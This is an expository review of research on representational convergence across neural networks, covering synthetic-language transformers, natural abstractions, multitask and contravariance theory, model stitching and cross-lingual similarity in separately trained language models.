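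In the researchers' artificial languages, a hidden symbol at the top of a tree expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and after four levels the result is a sentence of 16 words. Every level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol has four possible expansions. Languages A and B use the same rules at the upper levels. Below a chosen level, they have different rules and no symbols in common. To make a sentence and its translation, the researchers generate the upper part of the tree once and complete it separately in each language.

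The best way to predict the next word in these languages is belief propagation. It works upwards from the words so far, calculating how likely each hidden symbol is at each level, and then works back down to the next word. Halfway through, the calculation contains probabilities for the upper symbols, which are the same in both languages. It also contains information about the lower symbols, because the downward steps use it. If the successive layers of a network carry out these steps, translations should look most alike in the middle layers without becoming identical. The similarity should weaken as the languages share fewer levels.

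Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers to test these predictions. They measured similarity with information imbalance. For each sentence, they took its nearest neighbour in one representation and found that neighbour's rank by distance in the other. They then averaged the ranks over all N sentences and multiplied by 2/N, so a score near 0 means close agreement and a score of 1 means no relation. With 2,048 sentences, an average rank of 512 gives 0.5.

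A single transformer trained on both languages behaved as predicted, and so did two transformers with different random starts, one trained on language A and the other on language B. Their representations of translated sentences were most similar in the middle layers, and were more similar when the languages shared more levels. The mutual nearest-neighbour score showed the same trends.

In the main experiments, a tenth of the language-specific parts of each sentence is swapped for their equivalents in the other language. This mixing could give separately trained networks some data in common. Doshi and colleagues repeated the comparisons without mixing, and the similarity remained. In this case, its pattern across the layers fitted a shorter version of belief propagation, in which similarity peaks just before the output.

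The size of the training set also mattered. Networks trained on little data learned only the lower rules, and their representations of translations had little in common. The representations became similar once the networks had learned the shared levels. A common structure in the world therefore makes networks alike only if they learn it, and these networks learned it because it helped them predict the next word. An objective that could be met using the lower levels alone would not require them to learn it.

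Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similar geometry from common coordinates. They trained a simple classifier to predict an upper-level symbol from a bilingual network's representations of language A, then applied it to language B. Without mixed sentences, the classifier did not transfer well however much data the network had seen, even though the two languages' representations had similar geometry. Adding mixed sentences made it transfer, and the amount of data required was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing.

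The theory also predicts a pattern in real language models. The part of each layer that can be predicted from the layer before should contain mostly older, language-specific information, so subtracting it should make translations look more alike. It did across most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, on English sentences paired with Romanian and Polish translations. This supports the account of how layers divide the work, but each model had learned from several languages at once. The evidence that separately trained networks can align comes from the artificial languages, where both networks have the same architecture and objective and the upper rules are identical by design.

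### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth proposed a related view, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It holds that, for most physical systems, only a small amount of information is relevant "far away" from the system, and that this information corresponds to the concepts people ordinarily use. It also holds that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same concepts. For instance, someone across the room from a gas can predict most of its effects from its temperature, pressure and volume, without tracking its vast number of molecules. On this view, systems with different goals would arrive at the same summaries because of how the world is structured.

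*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which concepts can be translated between two agents. The agents make the same predictions about what they can observe, but may explain their observations with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent is natural if the parts of a system are approximately independent once its value is known, and if any one part is enough to recover it. For example, the bias of a coin is a natural latent when the coin is tossed thousands of times. Once the bias is known, the first half of the tosses doesn't help predict the second half, and the bias can be estimated almost exactly from either half. If one agent's latents meet these conditions, they must be a function of the other agent's latents. The result holds approximately if the conditions are approximately true.

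The theorem assumes that both agents already predict the same observations equally well, so it does not directly cover a network that sees only images and another that reads only text. It also leaves open the empirical question of how many natural latents the world contains. Goals may also matter, because an agent that had to track one particular molecule would need information that temperature leaves out. The argument therefore works best for the many goals that depend on a system's effects at a distance.

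### Statistics of the data or a model of reality

*Reality and Practice* accepts that networks are converging, and accepts the mathematics, but rejects the Platonic interpretation. The similarity measures compare only relations between inputs. Huh and colleagues' derivation ends in a co-occurrence statistic of the distribution that generates the data, and does not require an ideal reality behind that distribution. The paper draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to suggest that categories are useful groupings held together by overlapping resemblances. Images and words match because people use them together, within the limits set by the physical world. The common geometry would then reflect human practice at a particular time and could change as that practice changes.

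Huh and colleagues allow for a reading of this kind, noting that an "event" could simply be an index that links observations, with no further physical meaning. Both interpretations attribute the similarity to statistics that separate datasets share, but they differ on how far the result should generalise. If the statistics depend on human practice, networks that learn from data gathered in a very different way might converge on something else.

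*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the separate problem of determining what a representation is about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that if a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone cannot establish that the state means "dog" rather than "dog, or horse in poor light". The paper argues that matching similarity structures face the same difficulty, and that settling the question would require evidence of how the network uses the state. In the three-event world, dogs and leashes have the same frequency and the same PMI with cars, so exchanging their vectors leaves every distance unchanged. Two networks could therefore have identical geometry, and we still couldn't tell from it which vector stood for the dog.

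## Theory: how many tasks could narrow the choice of representation

The derivations from a common world work for a network with any number of tasks. A rival account attributes convergence to the number of tasks. According to the multitask scaling hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, each training example and each task further constrains a network's representation, so fewer representations can meet all the constraints as examples and tasks are added. Two networks with broad goals would then have few suitable representations, and would probably end up with similar ones even if they shared no training data.

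### Fewer solutions to more tasks

Let S₁ be the set of representations that are good enough for task 1, S₂ the set for task 2, and so on. A network that has to do all N tasks needs a representation that belongs to every one of these sets:

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_N

Adding a task can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it. For example, a network that only has to tell animals from vehicles can give dogs and wolves the same vector, but one that must also tell pets from wild animals has to give them different vectors.

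This argument is valid, but it isn't enough to establish the hypothesis. It only compares a set of tasks with a larger set that contains it. Two networks trained on different tasks could each have only a few representations that solve all their tasks, yet have none in common. A small set can also contain very different representations. And adding a task doesn't narrow the set if every representation that solves the old tasks already solves the new one.

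Huh and colleagues treat some image objectives as many tasks in one, as they do next-word prediction. A masked autoencoder, for instance, learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, and each choice of hidden parts is a different problem. They expect such objectives to constrain a network more than one classification task would. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a varied set of visual tasks had more similar representations than the weaker ones did. But those tasks measured what the models could do after training, not how many tasks they had trained on, and the models also differed in architecture, objective and data.

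Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had proposed a closely related idea, the contravariance principle, to explain why networks trained on hard tasks come to resemble brains. The name refers to the fact that, for networks of a given size, the number of solutions falls as a task gets harder, so any two solutions are more likely to be similar. The principle concerns the difficulty of tasks rather than their number. A single hard task, such as naming a thousand kinds of object, may constrain a network more than a dozen easy ones.

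*Contravariance Theory* turns the principle into theorems. It measures a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of units in a layer whose on–off behaviour a network needs to reach a given loss. Suppose two networks solve the task, and in two successive layers one network's representations are a linear transformation of the other's. If the earlier layer has d units and the task makes proper use of them, at least a fraction m/d of those units must each match a single unit in the other network, up to scale. So if a task needs 600 of a layer's 768 units, at least 78 per cent of the layer's units have a counterpart. The proof relies on the kink in a unit's response where it switches on. A linear map cannot smooth out a kink, so the other network must have a unit that switches at the same point.

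A further theorem covers networks with no redundant units. If two such networks agree up to a linear map at the last layer, they must also agree at the layer before it, and so on back towards the input. Exceptions have probability zero if all parameter values are equally likely, although training might favour them. Yamins and Nayebi, who proved these results, leave for future work the question of whether real networks have so little redundancy.

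Both theorems concern two solutions to the same task. The Platonic hypothesis is about networks trained on different tasks, and Yamins and Nayebi expect much less similarity in that case. Their results therefore help explain why two image classifiers trained on the same labels have similar representations, but not why an image classifier's representations should resemble a language model's.

### Locating a point from many decisions

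Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a result relating the number of tasks to the content of a representation. In their setting, the state of the world is a list of D numbers, x*, such as the ripeness and size of a fruit. At each time step, the network receives only a noisy measurement of x*, scrambled by a fixed transformation that loses no information. It has to use these measurements to answer N yes–no questions about x* simultaneously.

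Question i is whether cᵢ · x* is greater than bᵢ, which is equivalent to which side of a straight boundary x* lies on. The direction cᵢ is perpendicular to the boundary, and bᵢ fixes the boundary's position. For each question, an optimal network outputs the exact probability that the answer is yes, given the measurements so far.

The theorem requires at least D tasks, task directions that span all D dimensions, and some noise in the measurements. When these conditions hold, the network's internal state must encode μ, the best estimate of x* that the measurements allow. With ordinary Gaussian noise, μ is the average of the unscrambled measurements.

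The proof treats each output as a distance. If x* probably lies far inside the "yes" side of a boundary, the probability of yes is close to 1, and if x* is near the boundary, the probability is close to a half. For directions of length 1, noise of standard deviation σ and t measurements,

probability of yes = Φ[(cᵢ · μ − bᵢ)√t / σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the position of μ gives

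cᵢ · μ = bᵢ + (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(probability of yes)

Suppose D is 2, σ is 0.2 and the network has received four measurements, so σ/√t is 0.1. The two questions are whether x₁ is above 0 and whether x₂ is above 0.1. If the outputs are 0.84 and 0.16, μ lies one standard deviation above the first boundary and one below the second, at (0.1, 0). Anyone who knows the boundaries and the noise can work out μ from the two outputs. Since the network calculates its outputs from its internal state, that state must also contain μ.

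The example also shows why the conditions matter. If the second question had been whether x₁ is above 0.1, neither output would depend on x₂, and the network could discard x₂. A hundred more questions about x₁ would not change this. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the outputs would show which side of each boundary an input is on but not how far it is from the boundary.

Vafidis and colleagues also show that a linear decoder can approximately recover μ, because a network's output units commonly apply an S-shaped function that closely resembles Φ, and the two curves nearly cancel. When the boundaries are random and there are many more tasks than dimensions, the separate variables also end up at right angles to one another. If the network's errors on its tasks are independent, the error in the encoded estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

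They tested the theory on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. In the basic version, x* had two dimensions and the network received 20 measurements. After training, they froze the network and fitted a linear decoder to predict x* from its state, using only three of the four quadrants of the plane. In the fourth quadrant, the decoder explained a median of 96 per cent of the variance in x*. A decoder fitted on all four quadrants explained 97 per cent, and noise in the measurements limits the maximum to 97.6 per cent. With more dimensions, decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than dimensions and improved once there were at least as many. From that point on, decoding from small transformers was almost perfect, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks.

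In one experiment, they trained a recurrent network on two tasks whose boundaries together spanned both dimensions, but a cue selected only one task at a time. The network developed a separate set of stable states for each task, and the full two-dimensional x* could not be recovered from them. The result therefore requires the tasks to constrain the representation at the same time. It is unclear whether next-word prediction meets this condition, since a language model does different work in different sentences but outputs a probability for every possible word each time.

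Vafidis and colleagues conclude that networks converge mainly because their tasks are diverse and comprehensive, and offer this as a new perspective on the Platonic hypothesis. The theorem supports part of this claim. If two networks have different sets of tasks that each span the same space, both must contain an estimate of x*, whatever data they trained on. But both sets of tasks are about the same x*, so convergence still depends partly on a common world.

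Two networks can also encode the same information with different geometry. In the earlier example of the dog, wolf, car and bus, a linear decoder could read kind and size perfectly from either network, yet no item had the same nearest neighbour in both.

### When one task is enough

The idea that learning a good representation requires many tasks goes back at least to the 1990s. Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, argued that a single task usually contains too little information to determine a good representation. For example, a network that only learns to recognise the handwritten digit 1 could reduce every image to "yes" or "no", which is all its task requires but wouldn't help with recognising any other character.

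Baxter studied networks in which several tasks use the same representation, and each task has its own small output network on top. The number of examples required per task is then at most of the order of

a + b/n

where n is the number of tasks, b depends on the complexity of the common representation, and a on the complexity of an output network. If a were 100 and b were 10,000, a single task would need about 10,100 examples, but 100 tasks learned together would need only about 200 each. This is a result about how much data a network needs in order to generalise, and it leaves open whether two networks would learn the same representation.

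In the accompanying experiment, a network received a row of ten pixels in which a block of one to four adjacent pixels was on. The block could start at any pixel and wrap around the end of the row, which gave 40 possible inputs. Each task assigned yes or no to each of the four block lengths, regardless of position. There were 14 possible tasks, excluding the two that gave every length the same answer.

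Baxter trained networks on different numbers of these tasks, then froze the representation and measured how well new output networks could learn all 14. The error fell as the number of training tasks rose, as the theory predicted, but it was already very small when the representation came from one task.

Baxter explains that a good representation here must ignore the block's position and distinguish the four lengths. Any one of the tasks forces the network to ignore position. A single task may not require the network to distinguish, say, blocks of one and two pixels, but a continuous network is very unlikely to give them exactly the same vector. A new output network with large enough weights can amplify the tiny difference between the vectors.

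In the representation of one network trained on a single task, blocks of one and two pixels were almost on top of each other, while blocks of three and four were well apart. With more training tasks, all four lengths became well separated, and a block's position made less difference. So one task was enough to make the information available, but it took more tasks to spread the four lengths out. Similarity scores based on distances or neighbours depend on that spread, so they would probably have changed much more than the error did.

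Even here, which lengths the tasks distinguish matters as well as how many tasks there are. Two tasks can separate all four lengths, for example if one task separates one and two from three and four, and the other separates one and three from two and four. Repeating just one of these tasks, however many times, would give the network no reason to separate the lengths within each group.

### Coverage in a world of four variables

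A small calculation can separate the number of tasks from their coverage, which is how many of the world's underlying variables they require a network to keep. Suppose a world has four independent variables of equal variance, such as the temperature, brightness, loudness and humidity of a room. Each network keeps only the k directions in this four-dimensional space that its tasks require, all at equal scale. A direction can be a single variable or a mixture, such as temperature plus humidity.

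With enough test inputs, the linear CKA of two such networks depends only on how much their directions overlap. Write u₁, …, uₖ for the perpendicular, unit-length directions that one network keeps, and v₁, …, vₖ for those of the other. Then

CKA = (1/k) Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

If both networks keep single variables, this is simply the share of their variables that they have in common.

If each network's directions are random, the squared length of u₁, which is 1, spreads equally across the four dimensions on average, so an expected k/4 of it falls within the other network's k directions. The first network's k directions together contribute an expected k²/4, and dividing by k gives an expected CKA of k/4.

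The case of k = 2 is easy to check by hand if the networks keep single variables. There are six ways to pick two variables out of four. For any given pair, one of the six is identical to it and scores 1, four share one variable with it and score 0.5, and one shares none and scores 0. The average score is 3/6, or 0.5.

| What the first network's tasks need | What the second network's tasks need | Linear CKA |
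|---|---|---|
| Temperature (a hundred tasks) | Brightness (a hundred tasks) | 0 |
| One random direction | One random direction | 0.25 on average |
| Two random directions | Two random directions | 0.5 on average |
| Three random directions | Three random directions | 0.75 on average |
| All four variables (one task) | All four variables (one task) | 1 |

The hundred tasks about temperature could be to report whether the room is above 1 degree, above 2 degrees, and so on. A network that keeps only the temperature can do all of them. The single task in the last row could be to report all four readings. In this world, adding tasks makes networks more similar only if the new tasks require readings that the earlier ones didn't.

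In practice, more tasks often increase coverage. In the setting of Vafidis and colleagues, a direction gets more weight in the signals that feed the output units when more tasks use it. If two networks each have N random tasks in a world of D variables, the expected CKA between their signals is roughly N/(N + D − 1). With four variables, this is 0.25 for one task, about 0.57 for four tasks and about 0.93 for forty. Four random directions almost always span the whole space, but some parts of it get more weight than others, and adding tasks evens out the weights. An experiment that varies the number of tasks, such as Park's with networks that learn about a set of cities, may therefore also vary coverage.

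The number of variables in the world also matters. The scores rise quickly here because the tasks soon cover all four variables. In a world of 10,000 variables, two networks that each kept a random 100 would have an expected CKA of 0.01. Real networks could agree much sooner than this if their tasks concentrated on the same few variables, such as the kinds of object that people care about. The similarity would then come from the overlap between their tasks, so even two narrow networks could be similar.

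Equal scale is the other important assumption. Suppose two networks keep all four variables, but one represents temperature at ten times the scale of the other three. Their CKA is about 0.51, although both contain the same information. Full coverage therefore guarantees a score of 1 only if something else, such as the objective or a bias in training, also fixes the variables' relative scales.

### From competence to a shared code

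Other theoretical work concerns what an agent must know about its environment to act well in it. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions. These theorems seem to support the idea that learning a wider range of tasks makes representations converge, since all sufficiently general agents in the same environment would contain a model of it.

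The proofs show how an outsider could extract the model from the agent's choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a series of bets. Suppose an action has a fixed probability of opening a door. For each k from 0 to 10, the agent must bet on whether ten attempts will open the door at most k times or more than k times. If it bets on "more" for every k up to 6 and on "at most" from 7 upwards, the outsider estimates the probability as (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. An agent that usually bets well must therefore contain information about the probability, and more attempts make the estimate more precise.

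Richens and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations must encode a world model, because its choices are a function of those activations. But an observer cannot infer the form of the encoding from the bets. Two agents that bet identically yield the same estimate of 0.65, even if one stores the probability in a single unit and the other spreads it over thousands.

Nayebi comes closer to proving that two agents must form the same representation. If both do almost perfectly on the same family of tests, and neither keeps distinctions in memory that the tests don't require, their memories must match up to an invertible recoding. This means that each agent's memory state can be worked out from the other's. The result also depends on how much the tests cover, because distinctions they never check remain optional.

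An invertible recoding can still change the geometry. One agent might arrange four situations along a line in the order A, B, C, D, and the other in the order B, D, A, C. Each arrangement can be translated into the other without error, but no two neighbors in one are neighbors in the other. To predict similar geometry from equal competence, the theory must also explain why both agents would prefer the same code.

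A preference for simplicity does not always narrow the choice to one representation. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) gives a counterexample with three variables, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each of which is either 1 or −1. One representation stores the variables themselves. Another stores z₁, z₁z₂ and z₁z₃, which contain the same information, since multiplying the first two gives z₂ and multiplying the first and third gives z₃. The paper measures the complexity of a task by its degree, the largest number of stored values that must be multiplied together to get the answer. Both representations have exactly the same set of functions of degree up to 2, and the same set of degree up to 3. A preference for low degree therefore gives no reason to choose one over the other on tasks of this kind, however many there are.

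The two codes have very different geometries. Changing only the sign of z₁ changes one entry in the first code and all three in the second, so the two inputs are nearest neighbours in the first code but as far apart as possible in the second. The paper's theorem avoids this problem by including some tasks whose answer depends on just one variable, so that the network's targets practically contain the variables themselves. Coverage is already complete in this example, so the kind of task determines the outcome.

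### The same behaviour from different internals

Experiments confirm that networks can perform equally well while working very differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each generate a single image. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others learned to produce the same image by gradient descent. Their outputs matched. In the evolved networks, separate parts tended to control meaningful features of the picture. The trained networks often split the information about a feature into redundant pieces, which were entangled with the pieces of other features. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation and question the common belief that representations improve as networks grow.

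Generating a single image is a very narrow goal, so the multitask scaling hypothesis would itself predict that many different solutions are possible. The two groups of networks also came from different search procedures. The experiment therefore shows that networks with identical behaviour can differ internally, but it does not contradict the claim that many tasks would narrow the options. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary observations but disagree when someone intervenes on the process that generates those observations. Tasks that involve such interventions might therefore rule out some of the fractured solutions.

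Recurrent networks show the same variety even when they share a task, an objective and a training method. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several tasks on which networks with identical training settings found qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for networks that learned to switch between rhythms.

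Ordinary training may keep finding the same few solutions to a task even when others exist. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers trained a series of networks on standard neuroscience tasks and penalised each new network if a linear map could predict its activity from that of earlier ones. The new networks still solved the tasks, but with a different geometry, holding information in continuously changing patterns of activity rather than in stable states. Some did better than ordinary networks under difficult conditions absent from training. Similarity between networks is therefore weak evidence that a task has few solutions.

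The best support for the narrowing effect in this kind of network comes from Huang and colleagues (2025), whose work is summarised in *Contravariance Theory*. When they trained recurrent networks on harder tasks, networks with different random starts became more alike in how their activity changed over time, even though their connection strengths became less alike. The contravariance principle predicts this for a single task. The result doesn't show whether networks with different tasks would also become more alike as their goals became broader.

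## Networks trained on separate samples or separate languages

If two networks resemble each other only because they learned from the same examples, the resemblance should disappear when they learn from separate examples. Researchers have tested this by training networks on separate sets of photographs or speech recordings and, most thoroughly, by training language models on different languages. The networks in each comparison still have the same type of input and nearly always the same objective.

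### Separate photographs

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, built hybrid image classifiers by joining the first layers of one network to the remaining layers of another. The second network was always one trained on ImageNet. Between the two parts they put a stitching layer, a set of linear filters that converts the first network's activations into a form the second can use, and they trained only this layer. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that the hybrids misclassified.

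| Layers taken from the first network | First network trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet and Places | Trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The intact ImageNet network also misclassified 43 per cent, and a hybrid without a stitching layer misclassified more than 99 per cent. With a stitching layer, the first two layers were therefore nearly interchangeable, even though the networks had learned from different photographs. By the fifth layer, substituting the Places network worked much less well than substituting a second ImageNet network, although the hybrid still did far better than guessing.

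These networks were trained on different photographs and different kinds of labels, since ImageNet labels name objects and Places labels name scenes. Either difference could explain the extra errors. The stitching layer was also trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and its filters can stretch some directions and shrink others. A successful hybrid therefore shows that the first network's layers contain the information the second network uses, but the photographs represented as most similar to a given photograph could still differ between the two networks.

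In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues avoided the difference in labels by training one denoiser on each of two non-overlapping samples from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. A denoiser learns to recover a picture from a copy with random noise added. Diffusion models generate new pictures by applying a denoiser repeatedly to pure noise. The researchers started both denoisers from the same noise and compared the faces they generated.

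When trained on up to 100 photographs, each network produced near-copies of its own training images. With 1,000, the output still resembled a training image but was distorted in places. With 100,000 each, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any image in either training set.

The objective helps to explain the agreement. If y is the noisy picture and x the original, the denoiser with the smallest squared error is

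f(y) = E[x | y]

which is the average of all the originals that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. Each distribution of pictures has only one such function, and two large samples from CelebA have almost the same distribution. What needs explaining is that 100,000 photographs were enough, since the number of examples required to learn an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues credit the networks' inductive biases, the restrictions that architecture and training place on what a network learns. Their denoisers favoured wave-like patterns that follow the contours of a picture. Some of this preference remained even when they trained the networks on artificial images for which it was a handicap.

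Both networks in the main comparison had the same architecture, so its bias could account for part of their agreement. The comparison was also limited to the pictures they generated. It shows that networks trained on separate samples can learn the same function, but networks with the same function can have different internal representations.

### One model per language

Two samples of celebrity photographs come from the same source. Corpora in different languages differ more, with different writers, different words and almost no sentences in common. To compare models trained on different languages, researchers have to use translated sentences as test inputs.

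In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors learned separately from different languages are arranged similarly, so a linear map fitted to a small dictionary can also translate words outside it. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Wu, Conneau and colleagues extended this comparison to BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words, by training separate models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. The models' representations of translated sentences were more similar, as measured by CKA, than those of randomly initialised models, and only slightly less similar than when a single model had learned both languages. Similarity was highest in the first few layers and between closely related languages.

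The largest study of this kind is *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), which used Goldfish, a family of small language models that each predict the next word in one of 350 languages. The main analysis covers the 36 pairs formed by English, French, Spanish, German, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Each language has models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text, adjusted because some languages need more characters to convey the same information. The models trained on the two smaller amounts have 39 million parameters, and those trained on the two larger amounts have 125 million. Each model has its own corpus, vocabulary and parameters, but the architecture is the same across languages.

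Zhou and colleagues gave each model the same sentences in its own language. They represented each sentence by averaging the activations of its words, either equally or with more weight on later words, whose activations can reflect more of the sentence in a model that reads from left to right. They also compared individual words with their translations. As a control, they shuffled the sentences of one language. These are the average last-layer CKA scores for the models trained on 1,000 megabytes, using FLORES-200, a standard set of translated sentences.

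| What is compared | Correct translations | Shuffled sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, later words weighted more | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Sentences, all words weighted equally | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Individual words | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

Correct translations scored higher than shuffled ones for every pair of languages and at every layer. Results on three other collections of translations were similar. The result also held for English paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic, where sentence scores differed by 0.39 to 0.58.

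Averaging over a sentence makes the models look much more alike than comparing them word by word does. One possible reason is that averaging removes details that differ between the languages, such as word order and grammatical endings. Another is that it preserves simple properties such as length. Long sentences usually have long translations, and even untrained models may respond to length. Such properties could account for part of the difference of 0.61, because the shuffled control does not correct for them and the Goldfish comparison has no untrained baseline.

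Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, compared English, French and Chinese BERT models on about 1,650 sentences from *The Little Prince*. They used half the sentences to find the best rotation of one model's space onto another's. On the other half, the correlation between the rotated and actual activations exceeded an untrained baseline by 0.115 on average. This difference rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers.

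The correlation of 0.115 is much lower than the CKA of 0.78, but the two measure different things. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary the most, whereas Zada and colleagues gave all 768 dimensions equal weight. A rotation in 768 dimensions also has nearly 295,000 adjustable values, which is a lot to estimate from 825 sentences. The study supports the claim that trained models match better than untrained ones, but its correlation probably underestimates how well trained models could match.

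The same study used a public dataset of brain scans from 112 people who had listened to the book in their native English, French or Chinese. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict an English listener's brain activity from the English BERT, then tested it on French and Chinese listeners. It predicted their brain activity too, mostly in the same regions, with slightly lower accuracy. This is mainly evidence that the listeners' brains responded alike. If they did, the English BERT could be used to predict French listeners' brain activity whether or not a French BERT resembled the English one.

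### More data and closer languages

In the Goldfish models, similarity between models of different languages rose with every increase in training data. The number of parameters stayed the same from 5 to 10 megabytes and from 100 to 1,000, so wider layers cannot explain the rise at those steps. Models that predicted their own language better also tended to be more similar to the others, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between average prediction error and CKA. The Platonic hypothesis predicts both results, but so does the simpler idea that models have to learn a regularity before they can share it, as the transformers trained on artificial languages did.

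Relatedness between languages mattered more than prediction error. Zhou and colleagues correlated measures of linguistic distance from the URIEL database with CKA across the 36 pairs.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with CKA |
|---|---|
| Difference in syntax | −0.64 |
| Geographic distance | −0.44 |
| Average prediction error | −0.43 |
| Distance in the language family tree | −0.37 |
| Difference in speech sounds | −0.12 (not significant) |

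The size of the effect is less certain. In the main text, the English-French pair scores 0.81 and the Chinese-Arabic pair 0.64, while the appendix lists 0.86 and 0.77 for what appears to be the same comparison. The related languages score higher in both, but the gap is 0.17 in the main text and 0.09 in the appendix.

The correlation with syntax suggests that some of the similarity between the models comes from the form of the text, because syntax should not matter if the models had learned only about the world their corpora describe. However, speakers of languages with similar syntax often live near one another and write about similar things, and the study does not try to separate these influences.

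The similarity could also have come from design choices common to the Goldfish family. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, built by different groups for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. CKA averaged 0.71 for correct translations and 0.18 for shuffled ones, and even the least similar pair scored 0.61. All five models are transformers, and the English and Chinese ones have the same architecture, although Zhou and colleagues describe the models as "sharing nothing but the objective of modelling text".

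Another comparison used models of the same language from different developers. The English Goldfish model and Pythia-160M, also an English model, have the same width and depth but different vocabularies, training data and training procedures. They were similar in the first and last layers and less similar in the middle. Two Chinese models showed the same pattern. But similarity between Goldfish models of different languages varied little from layer to layer. The recipe that the Goldfish models share may therefore account for some of the similarity in their middle layers.

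### Moving a fact between models

A high similarity score does not show that one model can use another's representations. To test whether it can, Zhou and colleagues first used about 4,000 translated sentences per pair to calculate the rotation that brought one model's last-layer activations closest to the other's. They then rotated the activations for about 1,000 new sentences and found the nearest sentence in the other language. This was the correct translation 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the rotation.

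More flexible maps did worse. A general linear map, which can also stretch the space, and a small neural network each found the right sentence 81 per cent of the time, although both came closer to the target activations in absolute distance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that stretching the space reduces the distances but makes the angles less accurate, and their search for the nearest sentence depended on angles.

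The rotated activations were still far from exact copies. In layer 8, for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese or Arabic, the remaining error was 79 to 93 per cent as large as the target activations. Retrieval worked anyway because most of the error lay in the many directions along which the target activations hardly vary. The models' activations are similar along the main directions of variation, which are enough to tell one sentence from a thousand others.

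The next experiment tested whether the receiving model could use the rotated activations. Suppose the German model receives the German for "The capital of France is" and the English model receives "The capital of Japan is". The researchers take the English model's activations at the word "Japan", rotate them, and substitute them for the German model's activations at "Frankreich", from a chosen layer to the last. The intervention succeeds if the German model then gives a higher probability to "Tokio". With 30 countries, there are 30 × 29 = 870 such combinations.

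| Activations inserted into the receiving model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Its own activations for the other country | 76–98% |
| The English model's activations, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random activations with the same mean and spread | About 50% |
| The English model's activations, not rotated | Below 50% |

The ranges cover French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese as receiving languages. The rotation was fitted to whole sentences on other subjects, not to this task. This is the strongest evidence in the study that separately trained models represent some things in compatible ways.

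The test is lenient, however, because any rise in the probability of "Tokio" counts as a success, even if "Paris" remains the more likely answer. The researchers also chose the starting layer for each language after seeing which worked best. When they fixed it in advance for English and German, the success rate fell from 85 per cent to 80.

With the layer fixed, they tested six other kinds of fact between English and German. The rotated activations always did better than random ones, but the difference was clear only for the four kinds of fact with the most examples. For a country's continent, the rotated activations succeeded 53 per cent of the time and random ones 5 per cent. For the composer of a piece of music, the figures were 79 and 64 per cent, from 56 combinations.

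### Marks left by the training data

Speech networks trained on different languages can be compared without translation, because any recording can be played to each network. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognisers on about 1,000 hours of English, French or German. They used RSA on 500 recordings to compare recognisers for different languages, and took the similarity between recognisers for the same language as the ceiling.

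In the early layers, the score between languages was only slightly below the ceiling for some pairs. Early speech processing therefore seems to depend little on the language, much as the first layers of Lenc and Vedaldi's networks depended little on the photographs. Plantinga and colleagues attribute some of the similarity to overlap in the task, since certain speech sounds are nearly the same in different languages. The common structure comes from human speakers, who all make sounds with the same kind of vocal tract.

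Their main experiment imitated children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language. They trained a network on German for 8,400 updates and then switched it to French. It ended up predicting French about as accurately as a network trained only on French (93.6 against 93.7 per cent). But its first four layers remained more similar to those of a German network than the French-only network's were, by about 8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 14). For a network that began with English, the excess was about 6 per cent, so much of the trace may not be specific to German. The trace also affected later learning, as the network with early German relearned it in 14 per cent fewer steps than the French-only network needed to learn it.

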